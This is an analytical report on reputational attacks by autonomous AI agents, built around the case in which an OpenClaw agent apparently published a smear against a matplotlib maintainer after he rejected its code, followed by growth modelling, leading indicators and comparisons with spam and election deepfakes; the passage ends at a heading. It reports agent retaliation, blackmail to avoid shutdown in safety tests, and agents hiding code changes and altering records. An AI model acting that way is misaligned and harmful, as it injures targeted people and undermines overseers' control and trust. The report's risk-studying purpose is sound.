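# Leading indicators that would separate escalating from self-limiting reputational attacks by AI agents

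## What is a reputational attack by an AI agent?

A reputational attack is the publishing or sending of damaging claims about an identifiable person or organisation in order to punish them or change what they do. People often do this to each other. In February 2026, an attack appeared that an AI agent had most likely researched, written and published without anyone asking it to. The target was a volunteer programmer who had rejected the agent's code. He predicted that such attacks would soon threaten the social order, but there are also reasons to expect that they won't.

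The software was an AI agent, which is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) run in a loop with tools. The model produces text, and a surrounding program carries out some of that text as commands, such as searching the web, editing a file, sending a message or publishing a page. The results go back to the model as new input and the loop repeats, for hours or days if nothing stops it. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it.

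### OpenClaw and the persona file

The agent in the February case ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It was released in November 2025 under another name and renamed at the end of January 2026. OpenClaw connects a language model of the operator's choice to a computer and a set of accounts, and the operator gives it orders through an ordinary messaging app. Unlike a chatbot, it can keep working without new orders, because it can schedule tasks that start it at set times to check for replies and look for something to do. With an account on GitHub, the site where many open-source programmers share and review code, it can propose changes to other people's software, argue in the comments and put up a website. The operator decides whether it must ask before it publishes. Many operators evidently prefer not to be asked. *An AI Agent Published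 a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes people who start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done.

A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so OpenClaw stores the agent's identity in plain-text files that the model reads each time it starts. The persona file, SOUL.md, sets out who the agent is. The default version, as Shambaugh quotes it in the second post of his series, includes the advice to "have opinions" and to "be resourceful before asking", and an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns more about itself. Anything the agent adds becomes part of its instructions in later sessions, and after a few weeks the operator may no longer know who wrote which lines.

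No single company can switch off all of these agents. Some run on commercial models and others on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. By February, the free software that runs the agents was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a plotting library for the Python programming language. People download it about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which outside contributions go into the code. By early 2026, they were receiving large numbers of poor contributions from AI coding tools, and matplotlib had adopted a rule that a human who understands the change must take responsibility for any new code.

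Around 10 February a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, home of an agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case under the same title as Shambaugh's post, notes that it answered an issue labelled "Good first issue". That label was the reason for the rejection as much as the general rule was. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken, because he wanted a newcomer to have a manageable first task. He closed the request. (The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine, so they would not have merged it from anybody.)

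The agent replied in the discussion thread with a link to a blog post about Scott Shambaugh and the line "Judge the code, not the coder." The post, dated 11 February and roughly 1,100 words long, was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It used his record of contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy for refusing a performance improvement when he cared about performance himself. It claimed that he felt threatened, was insecure and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". The agent invented some of the supporting details and took other material from a web search for personal information about him. In another post, it listed what it had learned from the affair, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

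The agent then apologized in another blog post. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects, as The Decoder reported in *An AI agent got its code rejected*.

Shambaugh published his own account on 12 February and asked for help working out how the agent operated. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. The record in Shambaugh's third post shows one continuous 59-hour block of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The agent published the attack 8 hours in. Shambaugh could not infer anything from the time of day of each action, because the agent was mostly reacting to other people and the pattern reflected when American users were awake.

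Within days the operator came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in the fourth post. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had put OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. They had told it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes, schedule its own work and blog about it often. After that, they wrote, they sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", and when it reported the angry reaction to its attack, they replied "you should act more professional".

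The operator denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand. The denial includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" is probably missing, since the clause sits between two statements of what the operator did not do. Shambaugh treats the passage as a denial. The operator also gave a conditional apology, which The Decoder quoted in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and its activity on GitHub stopped.

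They also released the persona file the model was following when it was turned down. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, push back against humans or AIs who try to intimidate it, and champion free speech. Its "only real rule" is not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. It doesn't mention retaliation. Shambaugh found it most remarkable that the file, a short character sketch in plain English, contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training.

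### Did anyone tell it to?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the piece without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack or watched it happen and approved, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

The 5% estimate is based on the fact that nobody had seen an attack like this before, and on an estimate by researchers at Tsinghua University that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, came from humans pretending to be bots. Nearly all the other evidence counts against it. A person working by hand would have had to research a stranger's coding history and write back-to-back posts of about a thousand words each, at a speed that Shambaugh thinks no human could manage. They would also have had to do this in the middle of a 59-hour shift, in a style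 full of the habits of machine prose. The operator's own statement, by contrast, rambles, has spelling mistakes and uses a different style of apostrophe.

It is much harder to tell whether an agent was prompted, and the forensic evidence helps less than it first appears to. We would expect the same speed, style, invented details and round-the-clock activity if the operator had typed a one-sentence instruction and left the agent to do the rest. Shambaugh made a similar point to Weiss in a March 2026 interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. He said that the attack took up one or two of the 59 hours, and that somebody could have been steering the agent for part of the time, though clearly not for all of it.

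Some evidence suggests that the operator did not order the attack. The operator says they gave no order, and the agent said in a GitHub comment that the operator's corrective guidance came after the incident. The agent attacked nobody else and apologised, which would be strange if a troll were directing it. No one had much reason to expect a blog post by an obscure bot to become famous. The persona file, if genuine, would explain much of the behaviour without any further instruction.

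But the operator is anonymous and has reason to play down their part. Shambaugh grants that the statement and the file could both be made up. The file matches a copy on the agent's blog, except that the blog's copy lacks the last several lines, but this is weak evidence because the operator could upload to the blog. The only logs are of what the agent did on GitHub. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story becoming popular on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. This suggests a possible profit motive, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the agent. Shambaugh thinks the attack staying up after the agent apologised for it suggests that no operator was around, but according to *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece*, in Financial Express, the apology was a sign that someone was monitoring the agent.

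Several observers thought from the start that a human was behind the attack. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* describes the agent as "likely prompted by its operator" without giving evidence. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued more carefully that nobody can call the attack autonomous without seeing the prompt. Willison thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, and added that deliberately getting one to do it would be trivial.

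The best arguments for doubting that the agent acted on its own came from readers of Shambaugh's blog. One, signing as "ag", observed that an operator would not have needed to ask for a smear, only for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, which few models would refuse. Another, Évelyne, thought the attack differed too sharply in tone from the agent's other posts. She suspected that an operator had been role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and retaliated under the agent's name. She added that, in her experience, Anthropic's Claude Opus struggles to stay in character even with much simpler characters than this one. That last argument is weak because no outsider knows which model was running that night, but the change of tone is evidence that cannot be rebutted with the activity log.

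Shambaugh's wording in March, "more probable than not", seems about right, and a precise figure would be hard to justify. The 75% also covers two different possibilities. The operator may have written a combative persona file and paid no attention to where it might lead, or the agent may have gradually made the file combative through its own edits, perhaps influenced by what it had read on Moltbook. The misspelt lines look human, while others look machine-written, and the operator claims not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added. Shambaugh guesses that it was a mixture of the two.

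### Why autonomy matters, and to whom

Whether a human ordered the attack or the agent started it on its own makes little difference to the person attacked. In both cases the post names them, search engines will find it, and there is no obvious person to hold to account. Shambaugh makes this argument in every account he gives of his case. If a human gave the order, one person with a hundred agents can now attack thousands of people, where a malicious individual could previously attack only a few. If nobody did, the software attacked a person for obstructing it. He adds that if an agent can begin behaving this way by accident, someone else can easily make one do so on purpose.

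Forecasts need to distinguish attacks that humans direct from attacks that agents start by themselves, because the two depend on different things. The number of attacks that humans direct depends on how many people want to hurt someone and how easy the tools make it. The number that agents start depends on how many agents are running, how often an identifiable person gets in an agent's way, and how often the agent responds by attacking that person. Agent-initiated attacks can therefore rise steeply without any increase in human malice, and their victims can be people against whom no one holds a grudge. Better training might make agents less prone to retaliate, but it does much less to stop an operator who words a harmful request innocently. So few cases are on record that anyone who misclassifies the MJ Rathbun case will seriously misjudge the rates of both kinds of attack. The reader "ag"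 also noted that vagueness about who acted allows people to pass off deliberate harm as a machine's mistake.

An agent's own attack is therefore worth distinguishing from harassment that a human carries out with AI. Matias (2026), appealing on the social network Mastodon for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, drew a similar line between unintentional and directed harassment and expected both to become more common. A commenter under Shambaugh's fourth post described the directed kind. She said she had deleted a social media page after a stalker targeted her with 300 bots that had her personal information. Nobody has verified her account, but it describes a familiar kind of abuse carried out with a new tool. Borderline cases will be common. For example, an operator who writes "respond how you want" to a combative agent has not ordered an attack, but has played some part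 in any attack that follows.

A reputational attack, as the term is used here, has a target and a purpose, which distinguishes it from a chatbot's accidental falsehood. The MJ Rathbun post names Shambaugh, shames him for a decision and presses for a different one. Its purpose is clear from the text, whether or not the software has feelings. ChatGPT also made up quotations from Shambaugh, which the news site Ars Technica printed in its coverage of the case. That error was not meant to punish him or to get code merged, and it reached the public only because a reporter failed to check it.

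The definition does not require falsehood. Shambaugh called the post defamatory in February, but by the March interview he had concluded that it was not libellous. The untrue parts did him no material harm, and some of the damaging parts were technically true and would only have been shameful if he had turned away a human. An agent that published only accurate, embarrassing facts about a maintainer until he gave in would still be carrying out a reputational attack, and probably a more effective one.

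### The prediction and its opposite

Shambaugh did not think the attack had done him serious harm, but he described himself as an unusually well-prepared target. He knew what OpenClaw was, recognised the author as an agent, had already scrubbed his personal data from the web, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. He claimed that the same attack "would be effective today against the right person" and predicted that within "another generation or two" of models, such attacks would threaten the social order.

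The prediction rests mostly on the scale at which agents can operate and the more damaging material they can gather. Courts, employers and newspapers rely on reputations being slow to build and hard to destroy, and on someone being answerable for what appears in public. Agents can link a person's scattered accounts, piece together information that nobody had connected, and threaten to send it, or a convincing fake, to the person's family. An employer's AI system for screening job applicants could also find an attacking post and accept it as true.

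The forecast is imprecise because a "generation" of models has no fixed length and nobody can count threats to the social order. Shambaugh has not been completely confident in it either. In the March interview, he described a race between existing institutions breaking and people finding a new way of working. He said he did not know which would come first, and he expected "a really rough ride in the next couple of years".

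The problem could instead stay small because readers discount such attacks, platforms and agent software block them, or developers train the tendency out of their models. Each of these reasons has some merit. Angry blog posts are common, and readers who learn that a bot wrote one may not take it seriously. MJ Rathbun identified itself as an agent and wrote like one, which made it easy to dismiss, though Shambaugh considers that luck and expects the signs to become less obvious. Two developers who commented on his fourth post, each promoting their own framework, described agents whose persona files can't override their limits, or whose posts wait in a queue until the operator approves them. A queue would have held MJ Rathbun's attack as a draft until its operator approved it. But operators don't have to choose such a system, and MJ Rathbun's operator had set it up to act without asking.

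Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write a piece like this if someone asked through their websites. He also found that chatbots often stopped when he asked them to research his case, and he attributed this to safety filters. Readers suggested instead that people had put a string of characters in the agent's code repositories that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. Shambaugh's broader objection is that large developers, whatever they train into their products, cannot supervise an open-weight model running on somebody's own computer.

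Reputational attacks by AI agents are escalating if the total harm they cause keeps growing as models improve and spread. They are self-limiting if that harm levels off or falls because attempts per agent, the success rate or the damage per success drops fast enough to offset growth in the number of agents.

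## How would escalation and self-limitation differ in numbers?

The total harm from agents' reputational attacks can be written as the product of four factors:

**harm per year = agents able to publish × attempts per agent per year × success per attempt × damage per success**

This formula is this report's own simplification and does not come from any published work on reputational attacks. An agent counts as able to publish if it can post or send text to other people without a human's approval. One campaign against one target is one attempt, however many posts it contains. An attempt succeeds if the target gives way, or if people whose opinion matters to the target believe the agent's claims. Damage can be measured in any unit, such as working days lost, as long as the unit stays the same.

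The success rate of these attacks depends on how success is defined. If success means that the target gives way, MJ Rathbun's attack failed, because its code was never merged. But Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the GitHub thread. That is one person's impression of some comment sections, but by that estimate the attack would count as a partial success if success means persuading onlookers. Anyone tracking the success rate over several years has to use the same definition throughout.

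In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack with the same four factors as the formula above, except that they counted human attackers instead of agents. For one of the nine, they asked nine security experts for estimates, had them discuss their disagreements, and asked again. The experts differed much more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about the probability of success, which has to lie between 0 and 1. No single factor accounted for most of the added risk from AI.

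Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The same caution applies to estimates for reputational attacks, where there is far less data. Numbers are still useful because, as the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out, predictions made with words like "significantly" are much harder to falsify.

### How the growth rates add

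When quantities are multiplied, their logarithms add, so their log growth rates add too. A quantity that quadruples in a year has a log growth rate of ln 4, or +1.39, and one that halves has a rate of −0.69. Harm grows if the four rates add up to more than zero and shrinks if they add up to less.

As an illustration, suppose the number of agents doubles every six months, attempts per agent halve every year, the share of attempts that succeed falls by 30% a year, and the damage per successful attempt stays the same.

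| Factor | Change over one year | Multiplier | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents able to publish | doubles twice | 4 | +1.39 |
| Attempts per agent | halves | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Success per attempt | falls 30% | 0.7 | −0.36 |
| Damage per success | no change | 1 | 0 |
| **Harm per year** | **grows 40%** | **1.4** | **+0.34** |

Harm still doubles in about two years (0.69 ÷ 0.34). Total harm could keep rising even if developers truthfully reported every year that their models attack people half as often, and researchers that fewer attacks work.

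For the growth to stop, the success rate would have to fall by 50% a year instead of 30%, since 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. It would have to keep falling at that pace for as long as the number of agents kept doubling. After five years, an attack would have to be 32 times less likely to work than at the start.

The result depends heavily on how fast the number of agents grows. If it doubled once a year and everything else stayed as in the table, harm would fall by 30% a year. If it doubled every four months, success would have to drop by 75% a year just to keep harm level. Many of these agents run on private computers, so nobody can count them directly.

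The four factors also affect one another. Frequent attacks may make readers more sceptical, and repeated successes may attract imitators. Whether harm escalates depends largely on which of these feedbacks is stronger.

### What could damp the growth

Readers could give less weight to anonymous accusations. *How online misinformation works* (2025) explains why they should, using costly signalling theory, which holds that a statement is more credible when the speaker would suffer for lying. Anonymous speakers have no reputation to lose, so their claims are less reliable on average and ought to persuade a rational reader less. This scepticism should grow as accusations multiply and readers learn how often they turn out to be worthless. But the same theory suggests that a pseudonym with a track record carries more weight than no name, which gives speakers a reason to build one. An agent could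 do so by submitting useful code under one account for several months.

Good evidence shows that people trust writing less when they know a machine produced it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. It also cites work finding that this penalty appears where readers believe some of the material is AI-made and some is not, which describes most of the internet. But lower trust may not protect the target as much as they would like. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels made people rate a text about a policy as less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy, but had no statistically significant effect on their support for it. Readers of a labelled accusation might likewise doubt the details and still think a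 bit worse of the accused.

An attacking agent has no reason to label itself, and readers often cannot tell that AI wrote a post. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that people generally trusted AI-written news articles about as much as human-written ones. Toxic language lowered trust overall, but in some cases people trusted a toxic article more if AI had written it. Readers therefore can't be counted on to dismiss an angry post because a bot wrote it.

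People who are unsure what to believe may check with a source they trust. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, describes a field experiment that showed some readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung how hard AI fakes are to spot. Their trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations, and their trust in the newspaper fell too. But their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% in the immediate aftermath, and subscriber retention was 1.1% higher after five months. If people turn to reliable outlets when they feel unsure, many false accusations would do less damage, provided that the outlets check what they print. Ars Technica failed to do this when it published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

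The formula doesn't account for the credibility that honest accusers lose when readers become more sceptical. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) uses a formal model to show a similar effect among human witnesses, whose motive to coordinate makes their accusations less credible. If readers learn to ignore all unsigned complaints, agents' attacks will stop working, but readers will also ignore a true complaint from a frightened employee.

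Institutions, like readers, can adapt. For example, employers can stop relying on unsigned web pages, and software projects can ask contributors to show who is responsible for them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that people may quickly develop new shared norms for judging what is credible, or trust in information may erode more generally. It also notes that current techniques for identifying AI-generated content are often easy to get around, which makes it harder to preserve trust by technical means alone.

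Developers can reduce attempted attacks by training the tendency out of their models. The best evidence comes from a test in which a model, working as an agent in a fictional company, can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has done it. Other harmful behaviour can remain, however. A later post on the Anthropic Alignment Science Blog describes agents in simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a human to act for them.

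Operators can restrict what an agent may do, or give it a better option when it is thwarted. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports another team's finding that an outside channel for raising problems cut blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models. That 32-fold reduction is as large as five years of yearly halving, but it happens only once. A single improvement lowers the level of harm without changing how fast harm grows afterwards. If the number of agents doubled every six months and nothing else changed, that growth would cancel the reduction in two and a half years. The channel would also protect people only from agents whose operators had installed it.

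### What could amplify it

Attacks are getting cheaper, which weakens some of the damping. People with something to gain will keep attacking as long as they expect to get more out of it than they put in. A 1% chance of success will put most people off if an attempt takes a day of work, but not if it costs a few cents. A falling success rate therefore may not discourage attempts, and some attackers will respond by making more.

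Agents and people can also copy one another. MJ Rathbun published its attack and the lessons it drew from it. Another agent searching for advice on a rejected contribution could find them, and so could a person looking for ideas. With enough copying, each attack would help produce more, so attempts per agent would rise with the number of attacks already online. How often this happens is an open question.

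AI systems may repeat an accusation to people who would never have found the original post. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept with no web presence, wrote about it on public platforms from ordinary accounts, and then questioned ten AI search services. Eight cited the invented material within seven days. In a separate trial, the researchers paid a commercial service $14 to promote a fabricated research topic. The service published 13 posts, and one AI search platform cited the service's material within an hour.

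In the same experiments, where articles were posted mattered more than how many were posted. A single article on a platform that the search services already favoured did better than more than 20 matched posts elsewhere. A self-hosted WordPress blog went uncited for a week even after 40 posts. This is mildly reassuring about MJ Rathbun, which published on its own site, but much less reassuring about an agent that can open an account on a popular platform. Of the 22 platforms that Liu and colleagues tried, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. They do not claim that anyone can reliably steer arbitrary answers. Their invented concept also had no competing pages, so the result probably applies more to attacks on obscure people than on famous ones.

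Search services do not screen out machine-written sources either. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the cited pages through a detection tool, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Neither audit tested accusations against a named person, so the chance that a search service will repeat one remains unknown. Blocking AI scrapers may also introduce errors. Shambaugh's blog blocks them, and he guesses that the chatbot invented the quotations attributed to him because it could not open the page.

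Cheap models outside any developer's control may matter most. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on artificial records of another model using tools. Its rate of leaking confidential information in a test rose from 4.6% to about 24%, and rose just as much when the harmful actions were removed from the records before training. Blackmail stayed below 3%, so the damage was narrow, but the result suggests that someone could train an agent to behave worse without intending to.

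A small group of agents that attack often can account for most attacks. If 900 agents each attack someone once a century and 100 each do so once a year, together they make 109 attacks a year. If the developer of the 900 eliminates the behaviour completely, the total falls by only 8%, to 100. The typical agent can therefore improve a great deal while the agents responsible for most attacks continue at the same rate.

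### Steady nuisance and rare disaster

Harm could also level off well above zero, rather than growing out of control or disappearing. This could happen, for example, if agents keep publishing crude attacks indefinitely but most readers ignore them. Such an outcome would count as self-limiting, although targets might still have to keep asking websites to remove posts about them.

Attacks can also escalate by becoming rarer but much worse. Suppose that in one year there are 10,000 crude posts, each of which takes up half a day of its target's time, and ten cases of sustained coercion, each of which takes up a year. Targets lose 5,000 days to the posts and 3,650 to the coercion, or 8,650 in total. The number of crude posts then halves and the number of severe cases doubles. Incidents fall from 10,010 to 5,020, but the days lost rise 13%, to 9,800. If both trends continued, the attacks would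 be escalating even though the number of incidents would keep falling for five years, so severity has to be measured separately.

### Why early totals cannot settle it

Even accurate totals would not separate the two trajectories at first. Mathematically, the difference is in how growth responds to what has already happened. As *COVID-19 Regional Waves and Spread Risk Assessment* (2022) explains for epidemics, the exponential model assumes that each case contributes the same amount to growth however many cases there are. The logistic model drops this assumption and slows growth as the total approaches a ceiling. If *n* is the number of attacks per month, *r* the early growth rate and *K* the ceiling, the equations are:

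exponential: d*n*/d*t* = *rn*

logistic: d*n*/d*t* = *rn*(1 − *n*/*K*)

When *n* is small compared with *K*, the term in brackets is almost 1 and the two equations are nearly identical. In the table, both curves start at ten attacks a month with an early doubling time of six months, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years from start | Exponential | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
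| 1 | 40 | 39 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 2 | 160 | 139 |
| 3 | 640 | 393 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 721 |
| 5 | 10,240 | 912 |

After eighteen months the curves differ by about 6%. That gap is too small to detect in figures that depend on victims noticing an attack, recognising that an agent was behind it and telling someone. By the time the gap is obvious, there are hundreds of attacks a month on either path. Other curves are also possible. *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase* (2015) describes outbreaks that grow more slowly than exponentially from the beginning, including measles in London in 1948.

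Slowing growth is not proof of control either. Spain closed its schools on 11 March 2020 and went into lockdown three days later, and growth in COVID-19 cases slowed. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to the figures up to 29 March. The model matched the past well, but gave a 26% probability that the measures then in force would bring the epidemic to a peak and a 74% probability that they would only slow it down. Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April.

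Castro and colleagues trace the ambiguity to how a lockdown works. It gradually lowers the growth rate to a new value, so the curve bends whether or not that value is below zero. Better data would not have solved the problem, because the range of possible futures was still very wide when they repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data from an uncontrolled epidemic. A new platform rule or a better-trained model could bend the curve of reputational attacks in the same way, and growth might then resume more slowly.

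The total number of attacks can fall before it rises sharply if it combines two kinds of attack. Suppose agents start 90 attacks a month by themselves and humans direct another 10. The first kind halves every year as training improves, and the second doubles. The monthly total falls from 100 to 65 after one year and about 63 after two, so the problem would seem to be going away, but by the end of the fourth year the total is about 166.

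A dispute about AI progress shows how easily people can misread a curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled human, for a model to complete it half of the time. It found that this length, called the time horizon, had grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. They claimed only that the data could not rule out either exponential or S-shaped growth.

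Later measurements contradict that S-curve. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling when it is steepest, so it can at most double from there. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about three and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it had revised those tasks since the data that Ge and colleagues used. But the gap is too large for either problem to explain. Another S-curve with a later bend could still be right. Only a few months of new data undermined a curve that had fitted the past very well, and METR had far better data than anyone has on reputational attacks.

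### What makes a good indicator

It is better to look for observations that are likely under one trajectory and unlikely under the other. Richards Heuer described a procedure for this, written for intelligence analysts, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then ask how well each item discriminates between the hypotheses, which Heuer calls its diagnosticity. They set aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, however impressive it looks. They then try to disprove hypotheses instead of collecting support for a favourite. The procedure is meant to counter confirmation bias (Dhami, 2019).

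The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic an observation is. It is the probability of the observation under one trajectory divided by its probability under the other. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Take someone who starts at 50:50 and learns that reports of attacks have doubled in a year. Suppose that this has a probability of 0.9 if attacks are escalating and 0.7 if they are self-limiting. The second figure is high because the number of agents is growing in both cases, and because journalists now know to look for such stories. The new probability of escalation is:

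(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

A doubling of reports moved the estimate by only six percentage points. A rise in the success rate among matched attempts, meaning attacks of similar severity on similar people in similar places, would move it much further. If that rise has a probability of 0.6 under escalation and 0.15 under self-limitation, where success would normally be falling, the ratio is 4. Belief in escalation would then go from 50% to 80%, and someone who started at 20% would move to 50%.

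All four probabilities are illustrative, and others would choose different ones, but comparing them can show where two people disagree. One person might think rising success is almost as likely under self-limitation, perhaps because attempts per agent could be collapsing at the same time. The two can then argue about that instead of whether the future looks frightening.

An indicator can also be weak evidence in one direction and strong evidence in the other. With the same figures, if reports failed to double, the probability of escalation would drop to 25%, because a failure to double has a probability of only 0.1 under escalation and 0.3 under self-limitation. We would therefore learn more from a year without a doubling than from a year with one, as long as people were still looking for attacks and reporting them. We also can't just multiply the ratios for every worrying item in the news.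 More successful attacks will produce more reports, for example, so treating the two as independent would count some of the evidence twice.

A good indicator must also change early enough to be useful. Court judgments against operators might be excellent evidence of serious harm, but they could arrive years after the attacks. In the worked example, harm grows by 40% during a one-year delay, and it would quadruple if it doubled every six months. Tests of what new models can do can produce results before operators deploy them.

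Finally, the indicator should be hard to improve without improving the thing it measures. A platform can lower its count of attacks by looking for fewer of them, and someone who wants attention can stage an attack and report it. Safety tests have the same weakness. Anthropic found that training a model on prompts very similar to its blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail on the test but did not improve the model's behaviour in a separate assessment. Training on artificial scenarios of this kind brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training.

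## What happened with earlier kinds of automated abuse?

We can roughly test leading indicators against earlier kinds of automated abuse, because we know at least part of what happened next. Deceptive political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) were much rarer in the 2024 elections than many people had feared, while sexualised deepfakes of children multiplied. Spam still makes up almost half of all email, but email remains usable. AI-assisted fraud is harder to judge, because the FBI only began counting it in 2025.

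### Spam

In 2025, 44.99% of the world's email traffic was spam, according to Kaspersky (2026), a security company that counts scams, phishing and malware as spam. One year's figure doesn't show whether spam is growing, and even a long series would be easy to misread. A share can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow even if the amount of spam keeps rising. If the share doubled from 45% to 90%, the number of spam messages per legitimate one would rise elevenfold, from about 0.8 to nine.

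Spam's share of email traffic also measures attempts rather than harm. Email providers can divert a message before anyone reads it, and sender authentication lets them check whether it came from the domain in its address. Both defences lower the success rate without necessarily discouraging senders. The first sign that they were working would be less spam reaching people or costing them money, and the share of traffic might not change. The dangerous part of the traffic can also grow independently of the overall share. Kaspersky's users encountered more than 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before.

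### Election deepfakes

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would cause no such disaster. After that year's elections, they checked their prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, using cases from around the world compiled by the magazine WIRED.

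Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. They included parodies, chatbot errors and a candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. Another four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. The News Literacy Project found that misinformation about the US election used "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

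These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's list may be missing many entries, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133. Kapoor and Narayanan were also judging their own forecast. A small number of fakes can still do damage, and the researcher Daniel Schiff, quoted in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, thought that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. But 2024 clearly didn't bring the flood of fakes that people had expected, and AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

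Kapoor and Narayanan argue that producing misinformation was never the hard part, because someone still has to get it in front of people, and those who accept it mostly agree with its message already. They point to similar alarms over OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023, but neither model led to the predicted wave of misinformation.

Fear of being caught probably mattered too. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because hidden or hostile uses could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. In the most famous case of 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The audio cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make. The consultant behind it was fined $6 million and faced 13 felony charges. PolitiFact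 notes that nobody repeated the stunt.

The best early indicator would have been the price of a fake made without AI. Anyone could have found out in 2023 that a convincing one cost a few hundred dollars, which is trivial for a political campaign, so cheaper fakes were unlikely to change much.

### Sexualised deepfakes

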